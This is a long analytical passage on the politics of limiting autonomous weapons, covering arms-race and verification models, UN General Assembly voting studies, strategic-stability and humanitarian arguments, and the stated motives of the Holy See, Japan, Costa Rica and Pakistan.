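The political scientist Charles Glaser answered the pessimists in his 1994 article "Realists as Optimists". Like Gray, he assumed that states look after their own security because no world government will do it for them. But a state that arms may frighten its rival into arming too, and can end up less secure than before. A purely selfish state should therefore want limits on both sides if they would leave it safer than a race.

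Whether states would accept limits depends partly on the weapons. Jervis (1978) argued that cooperation is more likely when defence is easier than attack and when each side can tell the other's defensive weapons from its offensive ones. Two neighbours could then agree to give up tanks, for example, and keep their fortifications. Cooperation is also more likely if a country loses little when the other side cheats, and if a race would leave both sides much worse off. Defensive autonomous weapons are hard to tell from offensive ones, because the same armed drone can often guard a border or cross it.

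In a later article, *When Are Arms Races Dangerous?*, Glaser allows that building more weapons, rather than restraint, is sometimes a state's best way to protect itself. John Mearsheimer, a more pessimistic scholar in the same tradition, objected that the fuller version of the theory, which Glaser published in 2010, was normative and not explanatory, so it describes what states should do and may not predict what they will do. So even if limits would have been in a state's interest, we cannot assume that its government saw this, or that it supported limits for that reason.

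### An invented example

An invented example shows how the same fear can lead to opposite policies. Two countries are deciding whether to race to build autonomous weapons. For each country, winning is worth 10, losing is worth −10, and racing subtracts 3 whatever the outcome. The leader, with a 70 per cent chance of winning, values the race at 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 − 3 = +1. The laggard, with a 30 per cent chance, values it at −7. If the countries are evenly matched, each values the race at −3, because the possible gain and loss cancel out, which leaves only the 3 subtracted for racing.

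A treaty that both sides keep is worth 0 to each. If the other side cheats without getting caught, which happens with probability q, the honest country loses 10. The treaty's expected value is therefore −10q, and a country accepts the treaty if this is better than racing.

| Position | Chance of winning | Value of racing | Accepts the treaty if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | 70% | +1 | never |
| Equal rivals | 50% | −3 | q is below 0.3 |
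| Laggard | 30% | −7 | q is below 0.7 |

The lagging state would accept a treaty even if its rival had a 50% chance of cheating successfully, because it would probably lose the race anyway. Equal rivals also fear losing, but they would reject the same treaty and arm. A country with a hostile rival fears losing an open race, which makes a treaty more attractive, but it also fears losing a secret race after signing, which makes a treaty less attractive.

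A treaty needs both countries to sign, though, and this leader refuses even if cheating is impossible. A country with a smaller lead, and so a 60 per cent chance of winning, would value the race at −1 and accept a treaty if q were below 0.1. Each government decides based on its own estimate of its chances, so if both think they have a 70 per cent chance, neither signs.

A leader might also sign for humanitarian reasons. Suppose it attaches a cost, h, to racing because it expects the weapons to kill civilians, or because it objects to machines killing people. Racing is now worth 1 − h, so the leader accepts the treaty once h exceeds 1 + 10q. If q is 0.2, h must exceed 3, which is what the race itself costs. Fear that the race could start an accidental war would have the same effect, since that is also a cost of racing. An observer could not tell from the signature alone which of these reasons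 the leader had.

Higher stakes make a treaty harder to reach. An article in War on the Rocks, a website on defence and foreign policy, argues that rivals in an AI race may have little reason to hold back if the winner could gain a lasting monopoly. In the example, suppose winning is now worth 100 and losing is worth −100, while racing itself still subtracts 3. Equal rivals would then accept limits only if q were below 0.03, because trusting a rival that cheats is ten times worse than before, while racing is no worse.

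The example leaves out a great deal:

- Each country worries about the other cheating, but neither considers cheating itself.
- Nobody can punish a cheat later or go back to arming.
- There are only two countries, and each has a single set of values, whereas real governments contain people who disagree about both h and q.
- The chance of cheating is fixed, although inspections could reduce it.
- The countries cannot bargain. Racing leaves them with −6 between them, while a treaty that both keep leaves them with 0. The laggard could therefore offer the leader a concession worth anything between 1 and 7, perhaps in trade or territory, and both would be better off than if they raced.

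### Why inspections can prevent a deal

Rivals rarely make bargains like this, which is odd if they are available. The usual explanation is that each side fears secret cheating. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, find this incomplete, because a country can prove that it is keeping an agreement by letting inspectors go wherever they like. Their argument directly challenges Gray, since with enough inspection rivals do not need to trust each other, and it does not matter whether one of them has hostile intentions.

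Coe and Vaynman's own explanation is that inspectors can learn too much. Someone who checks a military base for banned missiles may also find out how to attack it. In their model, one country might arm in secret, while another monitors it and rewards it for not arming. Let λ be the chance that a secret programme soon produces a weapon, G the advantage the weapon would bring, and k the cost of the programme. S is the largest reward the monitoring country can offer, and τ is the chance that it detects a programme that has not yet succeeded. Leaving aside the discount for later payoffs, a deal can deter cheating if

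(λ + τ(1 − λ)) × S ≥ λG − k.

The left side is the reward that the country risks losing, and the right side is what it expects to gain by cheating. Closer monitoring raises τ, which makes cheating less attractive. But it also gives the monitoring country information useful in a war, and beyond some point that country would rather use the information than keep the agreement. A deal is possible only if deterring cheating takes less monitoring than that.

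Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War is an example. It had suspended its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes by 1996 but still obstructed inspections, and senior American officials concluded it was hiding weapons. Saddam Hussein had another reason to obstruct the inspections. Inspectors needed access to his palaces and to the office that handled his personal security, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams while the United States was trying to overthrow him. In captured recordings, he and his officials discuss whether granting inspectors' requests would endanger the regime.

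American and Soviet negotiators solved a similar problem in the 1980s. The United States first proposed inspections of missile facilities at any time and in any place, then decided it could not accept such inspections itself. The two sides later agreed on more limited ones. At one missile factory, a sensor would show whether a missile leaving the plant was a banned type without revealing technical details of permitted missiles. This compromise helped make possible the 1987 treaty that eliminated both countries' land-based intermediate-range missiles. Some agreements needed no inspectors, because spies and newspapers could keep track of battleships in the 1920s and satellites could later count missile silos.

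Many of these worries appear in private records, which is fairly good evidence that governments had them, but it is harder to know how often they were decisive. Coe and Vaynman calculate that the arms races they studied account for almost 40 per cent of all arming in the past two centuries, but this does not mean safer inspections would have prevented that much arming. Iraq also gives Gray some support, since the United States wanted Saddam gone and this was why inspections were so dangerous to him. In a 2026 book, Vaynman gives domestic politics a larger role, arguing that a change of leader or social unrest can create enough uncertainty for rivals to risk an agreement.

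The theory suggests that autonomous weapons will be hard to limit. Coe and Vaynman expect weapons that are small, quick to produce and similar to civilian products to need especially intrusive inspections. A drone that waits for a person's order may look identical to one that does not, so inspectors might have to examine its software, which its owner would want to keep secret. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) points out that small satellites and AI can make an agreement easier to monitor, but that the same information can give the monitoring state a military advantage.

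### How threatened states vote at the United Nations

If Gray was right, states with dangerous rivals should oppose arms control more than other states do. *External Threats, Internal Threats, and State Support for Arms Control* (Risse, 2022) tested this using votes in the UN General Assembly. Risse and an assistant read 1,178 arms control resolutions that the Assembly adopted between its 1994–95 and 2016–17 sessions, and judged whether each would strengthen or weaken arms control. They judged that about three-quarters clearly would strengthen it. On these, a yes vote scored 1, an abstention 0.5 and a no vote 0.

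Other resolutions needed different scoring. If a resolution tended to strengthen arms control but contained a controversial passage, an abstention still counted as full support and a no vote as neutral. If it would weaken arms control, even in part, a no vote scored 1 and a yes vote scored 0. Risse excluded almost a tenth of the resolutions because they were mainly about other subjects. Most states supported most of the rest, and the average score was 0.939. Japan had the highest average, at 0.980, and the United States the lowest, at 0.808.

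Risse then compared states that had a military rival with those that did not, adjusting for factors such as wealth, democracy, nuclear weapons and NATO membership. States with a rival scored only 0.001 lower, which could easily be chance. The data were precise enough to make a difference as large as 0.005 unlikely. A difference of that size would equal a state moving one step, such as from a yes vote to an abstention, on one resolution in every hundred.

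This is evidence against the idea that threats generally turn states against arms control. It is weaker evidence for Risse's own theory that a threatened state wants more weapons for itself and fewer for its rival, and that these two wishes cancel out. Threats might simply have no effect on support, as Risse (2024) acknowledges in *External threats and state support for arms control*.

By contrast, smaller states scored about 0.01 lower, or two steps in every hundred resolutions, when their rival was a major power (defined by Risse as the United States, Russia, China, Japan, Germany, France or Britain). Major powers that were rivals of each other showed no clear change. Risse (2025) argues in *Interstate rivalry, major power status, and state support for arms control* that major powers can shape agreements to suit themselves, so a smaller rival would give up weapons and get little restraint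 in return. Iran similarly complained that the 2013 Arms Trade Treaty would benefit countries known for aggression and occupation.

In the invented example, suppose that the leader writes the treaty and that, even without cheating, it is worth −5 to the laggard instead of 0. The laggard would then accept only if q were below 0.2, rather than below 0.7.

Risse also found that major powers with weaker rivals were more supportive of arms control. The leader in the example never signs because it would have to give up its advantage. A real major power may be able to get a treaty that restricts its rival and leaves its own advantage alone, so it could support arms control and still want to preserve its lead. Maurer's *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) notes that states often use negotiations to pursue competitive aims in the name of peace. During the Cold War, the United States favoured limits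 on the kinds of weapons in which the Soviet Union had the advantage.

The differences Risse found are small, and something other than rivalry could explain them. The finding about major powers with weaker rivals depends on just seven countries. Resolutions do not bind anyone, so a state can support one without giving anything up. Only about a sixth of the resolutions in the study dealt specifically with conventional weapons, and the study ends several years before the General Assembly's first resolution on autonomous weapons, in December 2023.

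Motives are also hard to infer from votes. Risse analysed speeches as well as votes in studying civil wars. Governments fighting a civil war were slightly more supportive of limits on conventional weapons than other governments. They cited their own war to explain their position in 122 speeches, 116 of which mentioned benefits of arms control. Some governments wanted to keep weapons away from rebels, some stressed the harm to their people, and many gave both reasons. In 1996 Sri Lanka's delegate condemned the devastation that rebels were causing with landmines, but also complained that a moratorium on mine exports had cut off supplies to government forces.

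### The danger that faster weapons could pose to everyone

In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (2017), the physicist Jürgen Altmann and the political scientist Frank Sauer argued that autonomous weapons could make arms races harder to stop and crises harder to control. Even a state that is confident of winning a race might accept limits to avoid these dangers. Altmann and Sauer both belong to a network of experts that supports limits on military robots.

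The fear of losing a race starts with the military advantages of removing the human operator. A remotely controlled drone needs a radio link, which an enemy can jam and which can delay its response, in some cases by several seconds. An autonomous drone can react at once. If one side has such weapons, the other has a strong reason to hand more decisions to machines, even if it would have preferred to keep people in charge. Neither side can easily judge the quality of the other's software, so both may assume the worst. The technology could also spread quickly, because much of it is software and commercial components.

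The danger would be greater in a crisis, when two fleets of autonomous weapons might monitor each other at close range, each programmed to return fire immediately. Nobody would have tested how the fleets interact, because each side keeps its software secret. If one weapon mistook a flash of sunlight for a missile launch, the fleets could start fighting before anyone understood why. Altmann and Sauer compare this with flash crashes in financial markets. In May 2010, for instance, automated trading helped drive US share prices down sharply within minutes before they recovered.

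They also worry that swarms of autonomous weapons could make a surprise attack more effective, perhaps even against nuclear forces. Each side would then have more reason to strike first in a crisis, a danger Schelling and Halperin described in 1961.

One objection is that people start fighting by accident too. Jervis recalls that during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, a Soviet officer had an American spy plane shot down against Moscow's wishes. Software would not disobey orders out of anger or fear. But Kennedy and Khrushchev had time to settle the crisis afterwards, and an error in widely used software could affect many weapons at once.

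Uncrewed weapons might also make some crises calmer. When Iran shot down an American surveillance drone in June 2019, President Trump called off a retaliatory strike, saying that killing an estimated 150 people would be disproportionate. He might have decided differently if a pilot had died. But governments may take more risks with uncrewed aircraft, so it is unclear whether uncrewed weapons would make serious crises less common.

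Some autonomous weapons probably make war less likely. A gun such as Phalanx, which shoots down incoming missiles, makes a ship harder to destroy in a surprise attack and so reduces the reward for striking first. The stability argument for limits is therefore stronger for swarms designed for attack than for autonomous weapons in general. A treaty on autonomous weapons would also leave some of the danger in place, because software that only recommends targets or interprets warnings falls outside the UN definition of these weapons but can still rush leaders into a bad decision.

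Not every government wants as much stability as possible, either. The United States has long tried to protect its allies partly by threatening to escalate a war. Gray argued that it could not accept so much stability that its threat to use nuclear weapons first lost all credibility. Schelling himself described "the threat that leaves something to chance", in which the risk of a confrontation getting out of control can make an opponent back down. A government that relies on this risk might accept some of the danger that Altmann and Sauer want to remove.

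Even a government that accepts their argument may decide to keep building. In the invented example, suppose that the danger of accidental war doubles the cost of racing from 3 to 6. The leader now values the race at −2 and would accept a treaty only if q, the chance of undetected cheating, were below 0.2. If a software update is enough to turn a remotely controlled drone into an autonomous one, the real chance could easily be higher.

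## The humanitarian and pacifist case, 2009 to 2021

The scientists who first organised against autonomous weapons worried about more than an arms race. In September 2009 Jürgen Altmann, the roboticist Noel Sharkey and the philosophers Peter Asaro and Robert Sparrow founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC) in Sheffield. They wrote in their founding statement that machines should not decide to kill people. They also worried that robots would make wars easier to start, and they wanted to keep nuclear weapons off uncrewed vehicles.

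For three years few people outside universities took much notice. In November 2012, Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic published *Losing Humanity*, which called for a ban before anyone had built the weapons. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots began on 23 April 2013. According to its *Consensus*, nine organisations led the campaign, and it soon had representatives in fifteen countries. The nine included ICRAC, veterans of the landmine campaign such as Mines Action Canada, and the pacifist Women's International League for Peace and Freedom.

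Governments first discussed the issue because of Christof Heyns, a South African lawyer who was the UN's independent expert on unlawful killings. His 2013 report to the United Nations Human Rights Council asked every state to stop testing, producing and using what he called lethal autonomous robotics until they had agreed on rules. States able to build such weapons said they had no current plans to use them. Heyns answered that armies had at first used aeroplanes only for surveillance. In the debate on 30 May, he warned of "mechanical slaughter" and asked for a "collective pause", according to *States discuss UN expert report on 'lethal autonomous robotics'* by Article 36, a British group in the campaign. Human Rights Watch's *Shaking the Foundations* reports that 117 parties to the CCW agreed that November to hold a meeting of experts the following May.

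The Human Rights Council deals with the right to life, so even supporters of limits with strategic worries had to talk about harm to people there, as they did at the CCW.

### Telling civilians from fighters, and weighing their lives

Humanitarian law forbids attacks on civilians and on soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. In many recent wars, fighters have worn ordinary clothes, and a person may be a lawful target only because of what he is doing at that moment. Telling fighters from civilians then requires working out what people intend. In a 2016 reply to its critics, Human Rights Watch argued that humans do this by reading tone of voice, facial expression and body language, that nobody could program a machine in advance to do the same, and that it was "not credible to assume a solution will be found".

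This argument is much weaker now, because engineers no longer try to foresee every situation. They train systems on examples, and today's AI models interpret pictures, speech and context far better than anything available in 2016. A better objection is that an enemy will try to fool the machine. Sauer (2021), in *Stepping back from the brink*, cites an experiment in which researchers made a model turtle that image-recognition software mistook for a rifle. A trick that works on one drone may work on every drone with the same software. But soldiers get fooled too, and engineers can reduce this weakness.

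Heyns, more cautiously, thought that a weapon set only to return fire on a traditional battlefield might comply with the law, while one that had to tell a civilian carrying a large piece of metal from a fighter in plain clothes might not. That seems to support restricting where armies use autonomous weapons, but Human Rights Watch replied that armies would not keep to the safe settings. Defenders of cluster munitions had argued that a commander could lawfully drop them on a lone target in an empty desert, and armies went on to use them in populated parts of Iraq in 2003 and Lebanon in 2006. Phalanx is a more reassuring precedent, since navies still use it mainly against missiles and aircraft after more than forty years. Which precedent a weapon follows probably depends on how useful it is outside its safe setting.

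The law also forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage. A commander has to estimate both and then weigh one against the other. Software can help estimate the harm, and air forces already use it to predict what a bomb will do to nearby buildings. The advantage is harder to estimate because the value of a target changes all the time. A bridge may be vital in the morning and worthless once the enemy has retreated over it. Dead civilians and captured ground have no common unit, so lawyers ask what a "reasonable military commander" would have done. Even two opponents of a ban, whom Human Rights Watch quotes, accept that setting the weights is partly an ethical matter.

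A commander could set the weights before launching the weapon. Human Rights Watch objected that the legal test depends on conditions when the weapon strikes, which may have changed since the launch. This problem is more serious on some missions than others. If a drone circles over a town for ten hours, a school below it may fill and empty, whereas very little changes in ten minutes over a patch of open sea. Limits on time and area, like those in the 2025 draft from the Geneva talks, would therefore deal with much of the problem without a total ban or better AI.

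### Who is responsible when nobody chose the target

Suppose an autonomous weapon kills a family by mistake. Human Rights Watch concluded that in most such cases nobody would be held responsible. A war crime requires an act and a guilty state of mind, and a machine has no state of mind. A court could not usefully punish it either. The commander did not order the attack, and the programmers and manufacturer did not intend it. Commanders can also be guilty of failing to stop a crime they knew, or should have known, a subordinate was going to commit, but the machine's act was not a crime, and the commander may have had no way to predict it. The victims' relatives could try to sue, but in the United States the government is generally immune from such claims, and so are contractors who built the weapon to the government's specifications.

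The steps are mostly sound, but they also describe much of ordinary warfare. Humans made every decision when an American aircraft destroyed a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in October 2015, killing 42 people. The US military disciplined sixteen of its members but prosecuted none, on the grounds that they had not known they were attacking a hospital. Autonomous weapons could widen the gap by turning more killings into accidents, but they would not create it.

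Lawmakers could narrow the accountability gap without waiting for better machines. Heyns suggested requiring armies to name a responsible person before each use, fit the weapons with recorders, and review the footage after every killing. He also suggested relying more on the responsibility of states than of individuals. Human Rights Watch doubted that governments would pay victims without proof of fault, and argued that compensation without blame would not be accountability even if they did. It may well be right about governments. But because rules like Heyns's could narrow the gap, the gap is a good reason to attach conditions to the weapons and a weaker reason to ban one whose owner accepts those conditions.

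### Dignity

Many campaigners would still object to autonomous weapons even if a machine made fewer mistakes than any soldier and a named officer answered for each one. Heyns gave their reason, quoted in JURIST's *UN rights expert calls for ban on lethal autonomous robotics* (2013): "Machines lack morality and mortality". In this view, somebody who kills should understand what death is and be able to decide against it. A machine treats a person as an object because it only assigns them to a category and fires. The argument applies to soldiers as much as civilians. Popes Francis and Leo XIV have also argued, according to Human Rights Watch's *Vatican Urges Strict Regulation of Artificial Intelligence in War* (2026), that leaving lethal decisions to algorithms shields politicians and commanders from the moral weight of what they do.

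One difficulty with the dignity argument is that an artillery shell cannot consider its victims either, and the crew that fires it may never see them. Defenders can answer that an officer decided to fire at that place and time. But an officer also decides to launch an autonomous weapon, so the difference is one of degree. It is smaller still if the alternative to the autonomous weapon is a tired analyst who approves whatever the software recommends. Human judgment can also be the problem. A soldier who shoots a prisoner out of hatred is exercising human judgment, but this does not seem to give the prisoner any more dignity.

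The central question is whether to use autonomous weapons if they would save lives. Suppose soldiers would kill a hundred bystanders in a battle and machines would kill sixty. Anyone who refuses the machines has to hold that dignity is worth forty lives, or else deny the numbers. Campaigners usually deny the numbers. Heyns was willing to consider putting dignity first, and wrote that if it is inherently wrong to let machines decide whom to kill, then no level of technical competence can justify using them. Better engineering can't answer this argument, so it is the most durable of the five in this debate, but also the hardest to settle. It is also narrower than it first looks, because it gives no reason to object to a gun that shoots down missiles.

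Human Rights Watch tried to give such moral objections some legal force through the Martens Clause, named after a Russian delegate to the Hague conference of 1899. Where no treaty covers a case, the clause still protects people under "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience". Critics call it a safety net for rare gaps in the law. Human Rights Watch answered that autonomous weapons fall into one of those gaps, because no treaty deals with them specifically. Opinion surveys can test whether the public objects to these weapons on grounds of dignity.

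### Easier wars

Heyns also argued that people avoid war partly because they do not want to die, to lose relatives or to kill. A government that can send machines has less to fear from its voters. It may then fight where it would otherwise have done nothing, so comparing a robot attack with an invasion by soldiers can be misleading. Total deaths could rise even if each war killed fewer people. If autonomous weapons cut the deaths in an average war by 40 per cent, for instance, two-thirds more wars would bring the total back to its original level.

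Critics pointed out that the same reasoning would make it wrong to use guided bombs, body armour or anything else that protects a country's own troops. Heyns replied that reducing soldiers' risk differs from removing it, and that if one side risks only money, the result is closer to one-sided killing than to war. He added that an enemy with no soldiers to shoot at might attack civilians instead.

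His distinction is reasonable, but remotely controlled drones had already removed the pilot. Autonomy adds less to the temptation to go to war than drones did, mainly by letting a few people operate many more weapons without a radio link. There is little direct evidence on how much this matters, because nobody can count the wars that governments would otherwise have avoided. Improving the technology would not help, because the more precise and reliable the machines become, the easier it is to decide to use them. Better targeting would not answer Altmann and Sauer's argument about accidental war either.

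### The humanitarian case for autonomous weapons

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, began his argument with soldiers' misconduct. He cited a 2006 survey of American troops in Iraq in which fewer than half agreed that non-combatants should be treated with dignity and respect. About a tenth reported mistreating non-combatants or unnecessarily damaging their property. A robot feels no fear or anger, does not rape, and has no need to protect itself. A soldier who cannot tell whether a stranger is armed may shoot first to stay alive, whereas a robot could move closer and fire only if fired at.

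With funding from the US Army, Arkin designed an "ethical governor", software that sits between a robot's decision to fire and its weapon. It checks each proposed attack against rules taken from the law of war and the robot's orders, and blocks any that would break them. Arkin did not think such robots were ready, and he supported a moratorium until they could do better than human soldiers. His position was much closer to Heyns's than one might think from the campaign's rhetoric about its opponents.

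The United States made a related case in papers for the Geneva talks in 2018 and 2019, citing munitions that disarm themselves if they miss, software that warns commanders about civilians nearby, and weapons that home in on a target more accurately than a person could aim them. In *Balancing the lopsided debate on autonomous weapon systems*, Jevglevskaja and Liivoja note that reports from the expert group at the talks listed the risks in detail but barely mentioned benefits, because many participants saw any discussion of benefits as a way to legitimise the weapons. Jevglevskaja and Liivoja argue that the benefits might sometimes be large enough to make using an autonomous weapon obligatory. Heyns had raised the same possibility in 2013, comparing it with the view of some human rights groups that an army with guided bombs ought to use them.

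The campaign's usual reply is that Arkin compares an imaginary robot with a real soldier. Human Rights Watch called it unwise to plan on technology that might never exist. In June 2026 the ICRC made a more empirical point, that civilians in the most technologically sophisticated recent conflicts had not fared better and had suffered "widespread and indiscriminate devastation". This is a useful warning against trusting weapons advertising, but it does not refute Arkin, because the number of civilians killed depends heavily on the attackers' aims and the losses they will accept, and nobody knows how the same wars would have gone with older weapons.

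Two other replies seem stronger. First, many of the American examples do not require a machine to choose human targets. A person can still decide on each attack while a munition is able to disarm itself and software warns of civilians, so a treaty could ban machines that choose human targets and keep most of these benefits. Second, a robot will be built to refuse unlawful orders only if its owner wants that, so Arkin's governor would protect civilians much better from a careless army than from one that means to harm them. Heyns remarked on how useful an army that never questions its commanders would be to a government fighting its own population.

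### Rosert and Sauer on the campaign's strategy

In 2020 Sauer and another political scientist, Elvira Rosert, asked whether the campaign was using the right arguments. They compared it with the successful campaigns against blinding lasers and anti-personnel mines, looking at how each described the problem, recruited supporters and pressured governments, and where it sought an agreement.

They had few complaints about the coalition's recruiting, which had brought in 160 organisations in 66 countries by May 2020. They objected to its main argument, borrowed from the campaigns against mines and cluster munitions, that the weapons could not distinguish civilians from fighters. This had worked against mines because the facts were simple and visible. Hospitals had counted the victims, and photographs showed their missing limbs. An autonomous weapon leaves no characteristic wound, and in 2020 there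 were no such photographs. The argument might also become obsolete if better software allowed the weapons to tell civilians from fighters.

Rosert and Sauer also thought it a mistake to treat autonomous weapons as a category, like mines, because autonomy is a function that an army can add to almost any weapon and switch on or off. The name "killer robots" attracted the press, but it made the subject sound like science fiction, which helped governments that wanted to call the talks premature. The campaign also could not follow the campaigns against mines and cluster munitions in leaving the CCW, because only thirty states supported a ban and no government had taken the lead as Canada and Norway once had.

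They advised the campaign to put the argument from dignity first, because technical progress could not undermine it and they expected the public to react to it more viscerally. They wanted a duty to keep humans in control rather than a ban on a type of weapon. They also suggested pressing the CCW to decide by majority vote, since the convention does not require consensus.

The weakness of the argument about distinction supports their advice on dignity well, but their evidence about strategy in general is thinner. They compared two successful campaigns with an unfinished one, included no failures, and acknowledged that their method could not show which parts of a strategy mattered most. The ban on blinding lasers might also have succeeded with a worse campaign, because the powers could do without those weapons. A majority vote would get around a veto, but it could not make the objecting states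 join the resulting treaty.

The campaign moved in the direction they recommended, and had begun to before they published. In 2016 Human Rights Watch insisted on an absolute ban. By late 2019 the campaign was proposing a general duty of human control, and it now asks for a mixture of prohibitions and regulations. By May 2026, Human Rights Watch counted 130 states in favour of a binding instrument. That figure is not comparable with the earlier thirty, because it includes states that would only regulate the weapons. The argument from dignity did not replace the older message. *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), which Human Rights Watch published days before the November conference, opened with the danger to civilians.

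The Red Cross took longer, studying the subject for years before it recommended new binding rules in May 2021. It has never asked for a total ban. It worries most that the user of an autonomous weapon may not know who or what it will strike, or when and where, and it now adds that AI whose behaviour varies from one run to the next makes this worse. In August 2026 its president, Mirjana Spoljaric, and the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, warned in a joint appeal that the world was close to crossing "a moral red line: the autonomous targeting of humans by machines" (quoted in Silverman (2026), *Pope Leo says AI ‘must be disarmed’ ahead of weapons talks*). A rule against such targeting would fit the dignity argument closely, since it would apply however accurate the machine was.

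### Pacifist reasons

A pacifist objects equally to missiles aimed by people and missiles that aim themselves. Pacifism is therefore a reason to want fewer weapons of every kind, but it offers little guidance on how much autonomy any of them should have. Pacifists can argue that autonomous weapons make war easier, but so can people who accept some wars and want to keep them rare. Three governments with an unusual relationship to war show how hard it is to identify a pacifist motive in practice. The evidence is mostly their public statements and how they treat other weapons.

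The Holy See, the government of the Catholic Church, comes closest to pacifism. It has supported a ban since 2014, and in 2024 Pope Francis asked the leaders of the G7 for one, saying that "no machine should ever choose to take the life of a human being". The National Catholic Register's *Can Wars Still Be Just?* notes that Leo XIV's *Magnifica Humanitas* of May 2026 was the first encyclical to make this appeal. Encyclicals are among the highest forms of papal teaching. In passages reprinted by CCJR (2026), a council of centres for Jewish-Christian relations, Leo calls the theory of just war "now outdated", because governments have used it to justify any war they liked. This is striking from a pope, since Catholic thinkers did much to develop the theory. Yet Leo does not reject all war. He keeps the right to self-defence "in the strictest sense", and a footnote recalls the strict conditions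 under which the Church allows military force.

Leo's reasons for concern about autonomous weapons are mixed. He writes that they make war more "feasible", which breaks the rule that force must be a last resort. He also appeals to human dignity and wants to avoid a race to develop the weapons. The Arms Control Association's *The Pope's Historic Encyclical* (2026) quotes his speech presenting the encyclical on 25 May, in which he compared "disarming" AI with the Church's long work for nuclear disarmament. He used "disarming" to cover much more than weapons, including the use of AI to dominate or exclude people. *Leo XIV. mahnt politische Verantwortung im KI-Zeitalter an*, a report by the Austrian agency Kathpress, summarises his message for the next World Day of Peace, which warned against handing military decisions to AI. On 30 October, Silverman reports, he asked the states about to meet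 in Geneva for "effective, informed, and responsible human oversight" of decisions about life and the use of force, a request that a government with no objection to war could accept.

The Holy See has no army, so it would give up nothing under a ban. Its consistency is better evidence of its sincerity, since it has held much the same position on armaments under several popes and in 2017 was among the first to ratify the treaty banning nuclear weapons.

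Article 9 of Japan's 1947 constitution renounces war, but the country has large, modern armed forces, depends on an alliance with the United States, and has stayed out of the nuclear ban treaty. In a paper for the 2019 Geneva talks, Japan said it had no intention of developing fully autonomous lethal weapons. It wanted any rules to cover only those weapons, and argued that other uses of autonomy could reduce human error and save labour. Saving labour matters to armed forces that struggle to recruit from an ageing population. These reasons are legal and practical. Public feeling against war may have made the promise easier to give, but a government guided by pacifism would be unlikely to have protected everything short of full autonomy so carefully.

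Costa Rica abolished its army in 1948, after a civil war, and a Costa Rican diplomat, Elayne Whyte Gómez, chaired the negotiations on the nuclear ban treaty. By 2016 Costa Rica was calling for a ban on autonomous weapons. In February 2023 it hosted a conference of Latin American and Caribbean states that called for a binding treaty, citing humanitarian law, human rights and ethics. Its anti-militarist history may explain why such a small country puts so much effort into disarmament, though the arguments it makes to other governments are legal and humanitarian.

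Self-interest could explain that too. When rebels invaded from Nicaragua in 1955, Costa Rica appealed to the Organization of American States, and the United States sold it four fighter planes for a dollar each. A country without an army relies on its friends and on rules that restrain stronger neighbours. Costa Rica would have good reason to want those rules even if nobody there objected to war.

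## States that expected to be outmatched, 2013 to 2024

On 30 May 2013, in the Human Rights Council's debate on Christof Heyns's report, Pakistan became the first state to call for a ban on autonomous weapons. At the first Geneva meeting a year later, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2014) counted four more supporters of a ban: Cuba, Ecuador, Egypt and the Holy See. Although Pakistan has nuclear weapons and one of the world's largest armies, none of the five was likely to have autonomous weapons before the great powers did. At least some of them may therefore have wanted a ban because they expected the weapons to be used against them, and their own statements partly support this.

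### Pakistan's reasons

*Report on outreach on the UN report on ‘lethal autonomous robotics’* (Wareham, 2013) printed the speeches as delegates delivered them. Pakistan's delegate, Mariam Aftab, took an argument from Heyns, saying that when only one side's soldiers are in danger, the result "is no longer war but one-sided killing". She added that the weapons would hurt developing countries most, because most wars since the Cold War had been fought there, and that cheaper wars would be more frequent.

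The written version of the speech also mentioned developing countries "who may not have access to this technology", but Aftab left this out when she spoke. It was the plainest reference to being left behind, and its inclusion in the text suggests that the worry was real. She may have cut it only to save time, since speakers had three minutes. But complaining about access can also sound like wanting the weapons, which would have fitted badly with a call to ban them.

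Aftab also said that restricting drones had proved almost impossible once they were in use. American drones had been striking targets in north-western Pakistan since 2004, and a lawyers' association said in the same debate that they had killed about 3,000 people in the country, many of them civilians. The British and American delegates correctly pointed out that drones are not autonomous weapons, because a human operator controls their weapons. But Aftab's point was that states should agree on limits for autonomous weapons before anyone came to depend on them.

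In October 2013 Pakistan told the UN that US drone strikes violated its sovereignty and that the civilian deaths broke humanitarian law. The same month, the Washington Post reported on secret documents showing that senior Pakistani officials had endorsed the strikes for years and received regular briefings on them. This makes Pakistan's public outrage look partly staged. It is weaker evidence that Pakistan's concern about autonomous weapons was staged, because a government can quietly approve of some strikes and still fear a weapon that stronger states could use without its consent.

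Pakistan has since given its reasons at greater length, in a 2016 address to the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, and in its *Proposal for an international legal instrument on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)* (2023), which set out a draft treaty for the Geneva talks. The table matches the main reasons from these two texts and the 2013 speech with the motives they fit best.

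| Pakistan's reason | Year | Motive it fits best |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons that take life-and-death decisions are "by nature unethical" | 2016 | Humanitarian |
| Software cannot replace the human judgment that humanitarian law requires | 2023 | Humanitarian |
| Developing countries would suffer most | 2013 | Humanitarian, or fear of being overtaken |
| States could secretly carry out targeted killings on other states' territory | 2023 | Humanitarian, or fear of being overtaken |
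| States with the weapons would lose few or no soldiers, which would multiply their force | 2023 | Fear of being overtaken |
| War would become easier to start | 2013, 2016, 2023 | Humanitarian, or fear of the race itself |
| Without limits there would be costly arms races and uncontrolled escalation | 2023 | Fear of the race itself |

Pakistan revealed its motives most clearly at the end of its 2023 proposal, where it wrote that if the talks failed, states would have to "defend themselves with the capabilities at their disposal" against their perceived adversaries. A government that cared only about civilians would be unlikely to hint that it might build the same weapons. Pakistan also insisted that military and security issues were essential to the Geneva talks. Every delegation there has a reason to sound humanitarian, so one that keeps raising strategic concerns is probably sincere about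 them.

The limits in the proposal fit both motives. Pakistan wanted to ban both developing and using weapons that attack without human control over the decision, and it wanted provisions for verification. A country worried about India needs a verified ban on development, because India could start using a finished weapon within days of a war breaking out. Another proposed limit would do more for civilians than for the balance of power. Weapons that a treaty still allowed should attack only objects that are military by nature, and only where no civilians are present.

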